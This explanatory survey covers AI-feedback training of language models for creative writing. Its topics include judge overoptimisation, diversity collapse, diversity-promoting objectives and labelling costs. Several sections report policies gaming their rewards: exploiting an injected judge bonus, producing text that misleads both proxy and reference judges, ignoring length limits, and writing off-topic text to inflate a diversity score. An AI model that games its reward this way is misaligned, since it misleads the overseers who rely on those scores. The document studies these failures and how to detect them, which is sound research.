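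Stories that earned high ratings could still be repetitive. When a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge was used to train a policy of the same size, 94% of the stories from the policy's best snapshot opened with the same line. The judge was given only two stories at a time, both for the same prompt, so it could not penalise the repetition.

### Would readers have agreed with the reference?

Nobody knows when AI feedback stops improving creative output, because no person rated the policies' stories. Gold learned from human-written stories but rated machine-written ones, so its 79% agreement with Reddit votes may not apply to the policies' stories. Raychev and colleagues also had a second AI judge compare stories from the best snapshots in two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (95% interval 42% to 63%), an inconclusive result.

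The difference seems smaller under the second judge than under Gold. Gold's ratings imply that the answer-only policy should win about 69% of comparisons in the setting with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 83% in the one with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Under the second judge, it won 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). The uncertainty in both judges' results is large enough to account for some of this gap, and the second judge used different criteria. The second judge is also a weak independent check because it belongs to the same Qwen3 family as Gold and the proxies.

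Gold is an answer-only judge, so it may share errors with the answer-only proxies, and a policy that exploited those errors would score well with both. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking when the reference was a reasoning model. In its experiments on general instructions, policies trained by reasoning judges scored better with the reference the longer they trained, while the scores of those trained by non-reasoning judges peaked and then fell. Using larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

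Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained make the two studies easier to reconcile. The successful judges in the study by Liu and colleagues had first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning. When the team skipped that stage and used reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev's team did, the policies overoptimised. For 4-billion-parameter judges, the two training methods produced almost identical agreement with the reference on fixed examples (85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect) but led to very different policies. In both studies, the judges that did best were the ones most like the reference, which could mean that they judged better or that they made the same mistakes as the reference.

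In the study by Liu and colleagues, the policies scored high largely because their text misled both the proxy and the reference judge. A separate AI judge is useful for detecting changes, but only readers can determine whether the writing has improved.

### Four causes of a stall

A reference score can stop rising for at least four reasons: the policy is exploiting the judge's errors, the judge can't distinguish between good drafts, the drafts are all alike, or the policy has reached its capacity. Finding the cause before changing anything is worthwhile because a larger policy won't fix a biased judge, and a better judge can do little when the drafts are identical.

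When a model exploits a scoring error, the proxy score diverges from the reference score, and some feature becomes much more common among high-scoring outputs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by introducing an error deliberately. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an AI judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The score without the bonus served as the reference. They considered exploitation to have begun once both the gap between the scores and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had passed set thresholds.

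Policies learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. They learned to do so sooner when the feature tended to appear in good responses early in training, probably because the policy was already learning to produce it. In fiction, detailed description might be such a feature. Good stories often have plenty of it, so a judge that overvalues detail would at first seem to be rewarding good writing.

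The bonuses also affected writing, although the training tasks were instruction following and health questions. One policy scored 4.5 on WritingBench before training, 4.1 after training on health questions with the ordinary judge, and 3.3 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On another benchmark with an AI evaluator, the scores of some policies that exploited a bonus hardly fell, and the team suspects that the evaluator also favored the feature that the bonus rewarded.

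A developer doesn't know in advance which feature to look for, but is more likely to find it by comparing early outputs with late ones than by reading each output on its own. An AI system that Wang and colleagues built to compare snapshots located the start of exploitation to within about 20 steps on average, while monitors that examined one step at a time missed it altogether in three of six runs. A developer can also compare 50 stories from the start of training with 50 from the latest snapshot by hand, list what has become more common, and ask readers to compare pairs of stories with and without it.

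Broken length limits are one of the easiest errors to catch, because a program can count the words. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Liang, Li and colleagues) describes a prompt about a petition to save *The Exorcist* that asked for a 66-word reply. A general reward model scored a 688-word reply 0.37 and a 58-word reply 0.22, but people rated the long reply 1 and the short one 4. A policy trained on that reward model would learn to ignore the limit.

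The second cause, a judge that can't tell good drafts apart, usually leaves the proxy score flat too. If the judge gives numerical scores, the developer can count how often all the drafts for a prompt get the same score. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from those judges, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. If the judge compares pairs, the developer can show it each pair in both orders and count how often it contradicts itself.

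Discarding the contradictory pairs removes only some of the noise. If 30 of every 100 pairs are contradictory and the judge has no bias towards one position, it may be guessing on as many as 60. Half of those guesses would be consistent by chance and stay in the training data, where they would make up 30 of the remaining 70 labels, or 43%.

Several readers should then compare the pairs on which the judge contradicted itself. If they mostly agree on which story is better, the judge is missing a difference that matters to them. If they are split, their tastes may differ, or there may be little difference between the stories.

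The third cause is that the drafts are all alike. The direct test is to generate many stories and measure how similar they are, both within one prompt and across prompts. Counting repeated opening lines would have flagged the policy with the 94% figure immediately. Another test is to give the judge pairs of stories of similar quality, written by several different models and labeled by readers. If the judge agrees with the readers on these pairs but contradicts itself on the policy's own, the problem lies mainly in the drafts.

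Capacity, the fourth cause, is the hardest to establish. The obvious test, training a larger policy with the same judge, can mislead. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter policy stopped at 1,488 with a 4-billion answer-only judge, while an 8-billion policy reached 1,736 with the same judge. But the 4-billion policy reached 1,719 with a 14-billion judge, so its capacity had not set the limit at 1,488. A developer should therefore blame capacity only after a better judge and more varied drafts have both failed to help.

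The developer can run a cheaper check first. The policy writes 20 or 30 stories for each of several prompts, and readers pick the best story from each set. Other readers then compare the chosen stories with ones drawn at random from the same sets. If they clearly prefer the chosen stories, the policy can already write better than it usually does, and better feedback could make such stories more common. If they have no preference, either the stories are too alike or the policy can't write much better than it already does.

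### When to stop

No published study has tested a complete stopping rule for creative writing. The evidence above supports running automatic measurements throughout training and having readers decide whether to continue.

1. Before training, set aside prompts that neither the policy nor the judge will see, and recruit readers from the intended audience.
2. Save a snapshot at regular intervals. For each one, record the proxy score, the score from an AI judge of a different model family, the share of contradictory verdicts, the share of broken length limits and the share of repeated openings.
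3. At set points, or sooner if one of these measurements changes sharply, have readers compare new stories from the latest snapshot with stories from the best snapshot so far. They should see the stories in random order without knowing which is which.
4. If readers clearly prefer the latest snapshot, it becomes the best so far and training continues. If they clearly prefer the older one, stop and go back to it. If the result is too close to call, train for one more interval and compare again, then stop if there is still no clear gain.
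5. After stopping, have readers compare the chosen snapshot with the starting model on prompts that played no part in the earlier checks.

Comparing each snapshot with the best one so far, rather than the previous one, can reveal a decline that happens in steps too small to notice. The last step guards against luck, because the winner of several noisy comparisons tends to look better than it is. Early checks should be close together because one policy in the fiction study peaked at around step 130.

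The number of comparisons needed depends on how small a decline the developer wants to detect. A drop of 130 Elo points means readers would prefer the older snapshot 68% of the time, and about 60 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting it. A drop of 60 points means a preference of only 59%, which requires about 270 comparisons for the same chance of detection. These figures assume a different prompt for each comparison and the conventional 5% significance threshold. With 270 comparisons, a result between roughly 44% and 56% is not statistically significant.

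Developers can also use the readers' choices to test the judge on the policy's current writing, by having it compare the same pairs and measuring how often it agrees with the readers. Its accuracy may be very different from what it was before training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge for software tasks that matched 80% of human labels on the small set used to tune its instructions, but only 51.9% on the full set.

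If the cause is an exploited judge, stopping need not be final. The developer can correct the judge with new human labels and resume training. Gao and colleagues estimate what this could add by assuming that the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. The gain then rises by

$$b\,d\,\log k$$

In the worked example, four rounds over a total distance of 4.5 would give a gain of 4.3 instead of 1.8. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as useful as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short.

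## Why does preference training make outputs more alike?

A policy can become repetitive even when the judge makes no mistakes. The usual objective does not reward a story for differing from the policy's other stories. A policy can therefore earn high ratings while nearly all its stories share an opening line, as happened in the study by Raychev and colleagues.

### How a small lead becomes a near-monopoly

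Suppose a starting model answers the lighthouse prompt with three types of story, each a third of the time. In the first, the keeper teaches the installer the names of the boats. In the second, he wrecks the machine, and in the third, he turns out to be a ghost. The three types score 8.0, 7.9 and 7.8. If these scores exactly match readers' preferences under the Bradley-Terry formula, readers pick the first type over the second only 52.5% of the time.

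The starting shares are equal, so the best policy writes each type with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$.

| Drift penalty | Share of the 8.0 type | Share of the 7.9 type | Share of the 7.8 type | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 7.90 |
| Strong ($\beta = 1$) | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 7.91 |
| Weak ($\beta = 0.1$) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 7.96 |
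| Very weak ($\beta = 0.02$) | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 8.00 |

With the very weak penalty, the policy almost stops producing two of the three types, which raises its average score by 0.1. Few readers would notice that gain in a single story, but someone who asks for ten stories will usually get ten of the same type.

The penalty controls how far the policy exaggerates readers' preferences. Readers favour the first type over the second by odds of about 1.1 to 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy writes the two types in that ratio. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it raises the odds to the tenth power, or 2.7 to 1, and with $\beta$ at 0.02, to the fiftieth power, or 148 to 1. Training may stop well before the policy reaches these ratios, but it pushes the policy toward them. Developers have a reason to choose a weak penalty, since the weakest one gave the highest peak rating in the fiction study.

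The winning type is often a safe one, because averaging over readers with different tastes can rank a story that few people dislike above one that some people love.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a second cause, which they call typicality bias. When two texts are equally good, they argue, raters tend to choose the more familiar one. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed text to be truer and better. Their model of the reward is

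$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$$

plus a term that cancels between answers to the same prompt. Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the text really is, the logarithm measures how predictable the starting model finds it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The best policy then becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

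Any positive $\alpha$ raises the exponent above 1, which makes common texts more common and rare ones rarer. If a starting model writes three equally good types of story 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, an exponent of 2 changes the shares to 66%, 24% and 11%. An exponent of 5 makes them 92%, 7% and 1%.

The test for this bias used 6,874 pairs of assistant replies that human raters had marked as equally correct. The reply that was more predictable to a base model (one with pretraining only) tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A reply one standard deviation more predictable than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating than a reply one standard deviation less predictable than its rival.

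This is good evidence that raters tend to prefer predictable replies, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Two replies can be equally correct while the more predictable one is also clearer or better organised, so $\alpha$ may partly reflect real quality. The raters were also judging helpfulness rather than fiction. Winning stories in LitBench often had an unexpected twist, so readers of fiction might have a weaker bias or none.

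The estimates are also a poor guide to how much narrowing to expect. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.57 and $\beta$ to 0.1 in the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. But the team estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a text of $T$ tokens, the matching exponent is $1 + \alpha/(T\beta)$, or only about 1.03 for a 200-token reply. The bias can still matter. If one of two such replies has an average log-probability per token that is 0.1 higher, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 1.8.

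AI feedback may also favor text that base models give a higher probability. In a second test, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs from four datasets, one of which GPT-4 labeled. This test didn't control for correctness, so the preferred responses may have been better.

Narrowing can come from training on instructions as well as from preference labels, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). When a prompt called for a random choice among equally likely options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities, could not fix the worst cases. In those, the favourite led by more than 14 in log-probability, so even a temperature of 2 would leave odds of about 1,100 to 1 in its favour.

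### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a way to make outputs more varied without further training. A model asked for one coffee joke tends to give its most likely joke every time. The method is to ask for five jokes with their probabilities instead, on the theory that the most likely answer to that request is a varied set.

The team measured diversity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, giving 1 for identical lists and a value near 0 for lists from unrelated texts. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity between pairs, expressed as a percentage. People also rated how much the two texts in a pair differed, on a scale from 1 to 4.

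| Task and measure | One text per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The method's reported 1.6 to 2.1 times increase in diversity is relative to single requests. For jokes, asking for a plain list of five already produced about nine tenths of the gain on either measure. For stories, people saw almost no benefit from the plain list, so asking for probabilities seems to have helped. The simplest version of the prompt also lowered an AI judge's quality scores, especially for smaller models.

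An independent test was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to a set of simple questions. After 50 answers, GPT-4o had covered 89.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 84.3% with probabilities. A small Llama model did about equally well with both. The questions were not creative tasks, but a developer could reasonably try a plain request for several different stories first.

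Newer methods try to build variety into the model. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, train a model to mark certain passages and write them more like a base model would. Annotators found its stories more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) adds more pretraining on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning. Starting from a more varied model makes sense because the best policy weights each story by its starting probability multiplied by its reward term.

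### Do different models write the same things?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in a product description for iPhone cases. Responses to a prompt for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, a larger one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver.

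Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this description inaccurate. They gathered 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and a weaver in 13.6%, which made the weaver less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In responses that Jiang's team shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%. The models had one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

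The similarity figures also need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with random pairs of responses, mostly to different prompts, whose similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and format, so they will score much higher even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 threshold. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt does not explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human answers to the same prompts, and the current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

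Different models may produce similar outputs for reasons other than preference training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from one another's models. In either case, a developer who collects drafts from five models may get much less variety than expected.

Schaeffer and colleagues also report an effective number of ideas, which avoids embeddings:

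$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of responses that use idea $i$. Ten equally common ideas give 10. The three types of lighthouse story give 3.0 under the strong penalty, 2.3 under the weak one and 1.04 under the very weak one. For the 617 responses that committed to a single time metaphor, the figure was 1.86.

### Giving more weight to unusual winners

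Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, change how much each preference pair counts. They first calculate a story's deviation, its average embedding distance from the other stories for the same prompt. They then multiply the usual DPO loss by the winner's rescaled deviation, $\delta_w$:

$$L = -\,\delta_w \log P(y_w \succ y_l)$$

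Here $P(y_w \succ y_l)$ is the probability, under the DPO formula, that the winning story $y_w$ beats the losing story $y_l$. The rescaling sets the smallest deviation for each prompt to 0 and makes the deviations add up to the number of stories. For example, four stories might have average distances of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. Subtracting 0.20 from each and multiplying by 10 gives weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. A pair won by the most unusual story counts five times as much as one won by the second most typical, and pairs won by the most typical story don't count. An unusual story gains only from the pairs it wins, so readers' votes still decide which stories the policy should imitate.

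The team trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on stories from r/WritingPrompts, using upvotes to decide which stories counted as preferred. The best model's stories varied in meaning almost as much as the human ones. A reward model trained on upvotes scored their quality slightly below GPT-4o's. Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them.

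| Comparison | Weighted DPO chosen | Other model chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Best story, against GPT-4o | 68% | 24% |
| More diverse, against GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| Best story, against ordinary DPO | 50% | 34% |
| More diverse, against ordinary DPO | 62% | 26% |

The comparison with ordinary DPO is the fairer test of the weighting, since both models learned from the same human stories. The weighted model's lead in diversity was statistically significant, but its lead in quality was not. The raters barely agreed on which of these sets was more diverse (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also read summaries instead of the full stories, so they could compare plots but not prose.

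The method needs at least three stories per prompt, because with only two, each is equally far from the other. When each prompt had at most four stories, quality fell, possibly because too many winning stories had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced the gain in diversity.

### How a diversity measure can be gamed

Average distance, which Chung and colleagues use, can give a high score to a set with very few ideas. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, replace it with a determinant. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), generates $k$ responses to each prompt and maximises

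$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\det L\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on diversity, not the typicality bias, and $L$ is the matrix of similarities between every pair of responses. Its determinant measures the squared volume that their embeddings span. For two stories with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, which is 0.75 when $s$ is 0.5 and 0 when the stories are identical. The next table applies both measures to sets of four.

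| Set of four texts | Average distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one story | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies each of two unrelated stories | 0.67 | 0 |
| Four different stories, each pair with a similarity of 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Four wholly unrelated texts | 1 | 1 |

Average distance ranks the two pairs of copies above the four different stories. The team saw this problem when it trained models to recommend a city to visit. A model trained only on reward kept naming the same city, and one trained with average distance mostly alternated between two. The model trained with the determinant recommended the widest range of cities.

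The logarithm of a determinant near 0 is a large negative number, so the team adds 1 to each diagonal entry of $L$ to keep training stable. Each response then gets credit for how much it adds to the set. If three lighthouse stories are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the fourth gets $0.69\alpha$ and each copy gets $0.29\alpha$.

The fourth text would get the same credit if it were a soup recipe. Another copy of the story would have got $0.22\alpha$, so the recipe gets a higher total reward if its reward model score is less than $0.47\alpha$ below the copy's. The incentive to write irrelevant text could be strong. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, compared with about 0.7 between different ideas in answer to the same prompt. An off-topic text therefore looks about three times as distant as a new idea. For a prompt about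 a frightened new king, one of the sample stories from Chung's model was about a child who meets spirits while diving. The story may have a link to the prompt that its one-line summary leaves out, but a reward based on embedding distance would favor it either way.

In experiments that included story writing, DQO increased diversity while keeping quality scores high. But a reward model assigned those scores, so the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

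Length can distort diversity measures too. *Diverse, Not Short* selects training pairs of similar length so that a model doesn't learn to raise its diversity score by writing less. Embeddings can also miss similarities in structure between stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the range of story openings and emotional arcs still narrowed after training designed to preserve diversity.

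### Filling a grid with different stories

A developer can also name the kinds of variety that matter and search for a good story of each kind. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) call this method QDAIF in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. It doesn't change the model's parameters, although a developer could later train on the results.

In one experiment, the team wanted short stories about a spy and a politician. It laid out a grid with romance to horror along one side and happy to tragic endings along the other. The model wrote the first stories from three handpicked examples, and the search then repeated four steps:

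1. Pick a story at random from the grid.
2. Mutate it. The program puts existing stories into a prompt as examples, and the model writes a new one in the same vein.
3. Score the new story. An AI judge answers yes or no to whether it is a good story on the topic, and the probabilities of the two answers give the quality score. Similar questions about genre and ending determine its cell in the grid.
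4. Put the story in its cell if the cell is empty or its present story has a lower score. Otherwise, discard the new story.

A tragic horror story is compared only with other tragic horror stories, so a slightly better happy romance can't replace it. The cells are narrower near the ends of each scale because equal steps in the judge's probabilities didn't match equal changes in the text.

The team ran the search for 2,000 rounds and added up the best quality score in each cell. QDAIF filled more of the grid with high-scoring stories than a search that kept only the 100 best stories overall. The measure favours QDAIF because the same kind of AI feedback also guided its search. Human raters also assessed a sample, and the team reports reasonable agreement between the human and AI judgements.

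The grid preserves only the differences that the developer thought to include, so stories in different cells could still share a narrator, a twist or an opening line. But the quality question covers relevance to the topic, so an irrelevant text should lose its place in the grid if the judge answers correctly.

Bradley and colleagues used a general language model to judge text by answering questions, partly because they were concerned about reward hacking. They report that pretrained scoring models, such as those that compare embeddings, were more prone to it on text. The language model can still make mistakes, and the grid tends to preserve them, because a poor story that gets a very high score keeps its cell until another story scores higher.

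## What does each source of feedback cost?

A reader has to get through both stories before choosing between them, so the main cost of a human comparison is reading time. Developers also often have several people judge the same pair and then discard the pairs on which they disagree. The cost of one usable pair is

$$\frac{\text{pay per judgement} \times \text{judgements per pair}}{\text{share of pairs kept}}$$

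Reading two 1,500-word stories takes 12 minutes at 250 words a minute, which costs $6 if readers earn $30 an hour. Three readers cost $18. If 60% of pairs pass the agreement filter, each usable pair costs $30. The pay and pass rate are assumptions chosen for illustration. With these reading times and this pass rate, each usable pair takes an hour of paid reading, so it costs one hour's wage at any rate of pay.

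An AI judge would read the same 3,000 words as about 4,000 tokens, or 8,000 if it reads the pair in both orders. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, that costs 1.6 cents, and the human comparison costs nearly 1,900 times as much. If the judge also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each of its two verdicts, that adds 10 cents at an assumed $10 per million output tokens, about six times the cost of reading the stories. GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 46% of the pairs in the WritingPreferenceBench sample, and discarding that share would raise the reading cost from 1.6 cents to about 3 cents per remaining pair.

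Lee and colleagues published a similar estimate for summaries at 2023 prices. They put an AI label at about 6 cents, based on GPT-4's price of $30 per million input tokens and processing an 830-token prompt twice. They put a human label at 67 cents, based on Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. At that rate, a human label for the two 1,500-word stories would cost about $6.60, close to the $6 above. Their estimate covers one human judgement per pair and leaves out annotator training, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge.

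### Disagreement makes pairs more expensive

When three people choose between two stories, at least two always agree, so a filter that removes 40% of pairs must require all three to agree. How many pairs pass depends on how clear the difference between the stories is. The table assumes that readers are paid $30 an hour and choose independently.

| Chance that a reader picks the more popular story | Pairs on which all three agree | Cost of a usable pair |
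|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | $21 |
| 84% | 60% | $30 |
| 70% | 37% | $49 |
| 50% | 25% | $72 |

In the last row, the readers are in effect choosing at random, and the developer pays the most for labels that carry no information about quality. Prices are likely to rise during training because a well-trained policy writes drafts that are closer in quality than early drafts, so fewer pairs will pass the filter.

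A developer can save reading time by having people rank several stories at once. Reading four stories takes 24 minutes, and a ranking of the four contains six comparisons. Judging those six pairs separately would take 72 minutes. The six labels carry less information than six separate judgements, because some follow from others. A reader who ranks A above B and B above C has already placed A above C. *Beyond Correctness* got a similar saving by having annotators score each text on its own, then forming pairs from the scores.

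### What writers earn for this work

Professional writers cost much more than $30 an hour. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, says its AI-training jobs pay $105 an hour on average, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Generalists who check AI search results get $50 an hour. One Hollywood screenwriter spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write creatively.

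Mercor's advertisement *Writing Expert* offers $75 to $100 an hour for reviewing and refining AI-generated stories and essays. Its advertisement *Literary Writer* (2026) offers $75 to $150 an hour for similar work on plays, novels and short stories. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that poets can earn up to $150 an hour. At that rate, the usable pair in the example would cost $150, plus whatever the recruiter charges the developer.

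Other platforms and jobs pay much less. World Journal's *時薪上百美元 編導人員轉行AI訓練人 嘆自掘墳墓*, a Chinese-language account of a Guardian report, gives a range of $12 to $200 an hour for screenwriters, directors and producers. Workers can also earn less than the advertised rate when some of their hours are unpaid. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, language workers at Outlier, another platform, said training and meetings there were mostly unpaid. Counting those hours, three of them estimated their own pay at roughly $4 to $7 an hour. None of the three is described as a creative writer.

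Current rates may also depend on a weak market for other writing work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) counts underemployed writers among the people who train AI systems, and World Journal links Hollywood writers' interest in AI training work to the fall in film and television production.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid trained writers $75 for each excerpt of 200 to 450 words. They paid judges $75 to compare the quality of ten pairs of excerpts, and $100 to judge ten pairs for closeness to an author's style, since that task included a third text. Each quality judgement cost $7.50, and three experts judged each pair, for a total of $22.50. The team used the majority verdict, so it didn't have to discard pairs when the experts disagreed. At those rates, the experts' judgements of all 240 pairs came to $5,400 for quality and $7,200 for style, and the 150 human excerpts cost $11,250. Each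 judge also had to write an explanation, so these prices can't simply be scaled up to longer stories.

### Costs outside the price of a label

Training annotators is a fixed cost, so it adds more to the cost of each pair in a small project. The 11 annotators in *Beyond Correctness* each completed eight hours of training, including 50 practice examples and group discussion of disagreements. Those 88 hours add about three minutes of paid time to each of the benchmark's 1,800 pairs. If the same team had produced only 200 pairs, the training would have added 26 minutes to each. Two creative writing instructors also reviewed every prompt, and the prompts that needed changes usually went through three to five rounds of revision.

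Finding suitable experts is slow and limits whose taste a developer can record. Mercor asks for at least ten years' experience, a substantial body of published work and recognised literary awards, though it will also consider editors and critics. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited only experts living in the United States, because their university could not pay people abroad who lacked American tax numbers.

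Human labels are also slow to collect. In the worked example, getting 100 usable pairs takes 100 hours of reading, and most Mercor projects offer only 15 to 20 hours a week, according to World Journal. Three writers would therefore need about two weeks. If the policy keeps training during that time, the labels will be for stories unlike the ones it now produces. An AI judge could label the same pairs in minutes.

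A developer who pays an expert's rate for human judgement may instead get an AI label worth a few cents. Mint reports that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly because the company has caught some of them using AI to critique AI output.

AI feedback may cost more during training than during labelling. A developer who trains a reward model pays for each label once, but one who uses a judge to score drafts throughout training pays for it at every step. Suppose a run has 460 steps, and at each one the policy writes eight drafts for each of 64 prompts. Comparing one pivot draft per prompt with the other seven takes 448 comparisons a step, or about 206,000 in all. The next table gives their cost under the same assumptions as before.

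| How the developer gets feedback | Comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge labels pairs once, to train a reward model | 10,000 | $160 |
| AI judge compares drafts throughout training | 206,000 | $3,300 |
| The same, with 5,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict | 206,000 | $23,900 |
| One human reader per comparison throughout training | 206,000 | $1.24 million |

The first row omits the cost of training and running the reward model. The last row would take about 41,000 hours of reading, so people don't score drafts directly during a long run. Running a judge on the developer's own hardware avoids the charge per token but uses processors that could be training the policy. When Lee and colleagues had a judge score outputs throughout training, they used the smallest PaLM 2 model to save compute.

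Votes from a public site have no labelling cost, so they count as zero in the formula. The expense is in working out which votes to trust. Fein and colleagues tested two less filtered training sets for LitBench, and the final set was about 4% of the size of the larger one. The team had to design filters for posting time and length, and still paid crowd workers to check the resulting reward model on new stories.

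None of these figures includes the cost of getting consent from the writers whose work is used. People who post on r/WritingPrompts write for other users, and most of them probably never expected their stories to train a reward model. For their author-specific models, Chakrabarty and Dhillon bought digital copies of the books, and the expense was one reason they covered 30 authors instead of all 50. Buying a book doesn't establish that its author agrees to the training. The same problem applies to AI judges, since language models learn partly from books. Chakrabarty and Dhillon discuss *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US copyright case in which the judge observed that Anthropic had obtained about seven million books from two pirate libraries. They describe US law as unsettled on whether training on a work is fair use, which would make permission unnecessary. A developer who later has to buy licences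 or discard data could face a cost far larger than the original labelling bill.

### Why cost per label is the wrong comparison

At the illustrative prices, $3,000 buys 100 usable human pairs or 187,500 AI labels. The AI labels are the better buy only if they contain enough of the same information. The general-purpose judges in *Beyond Correctness* matched its annotators' choices only slightly more often than chance. A developer who used such a judge would get a very large dataset with almost no information about what those annotators valued, and the reward model would learn any consistent bias in the judge's labels.

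Spending more on the same AI judge may not help. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 write 16 explanations for each ordering of a pair and averaged the results. This took 16 times as many calls, yet agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

Cheap labels can still be the right choice when their errors are random. In the worked example, $30 buys either one pair on which three readers agree or single readings of five different pairs. If all readers share the same taste and each picks the better story 84% of the time, the unanimous label is right 99% of the time. A label between two equally likely options carries 1 bit of information if it is always right and 0 if it is a guess. The unanimous label carries about 0.94 bits, and the five single labels carry about 1.8 bits together, so the single labels would be better for training.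 The unanimous label may be worth its price in a test set, where a wrong label counts against a judge that chose correctly.

More data does not compensate for errors that are all biased in the same direction, which probably explains why Fein and colleagues' larger datasets produced worse reward models.

Small differences in label quality may also have large effects on the finished policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies on labels from the same AI model. One set of labels came from a short prompt, and the other from a prompt that gave detailed instructions and asked for reasoning, which made each label more expensive. The detailed prompt raised agreement with human labels only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but people preferred the summaries from its policy 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The reward model used to train that policy was nevertheless less accurate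 at predicting held-out human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Dividing price by an accuracy figure would therefore not have ranked the two prompts reliably either.

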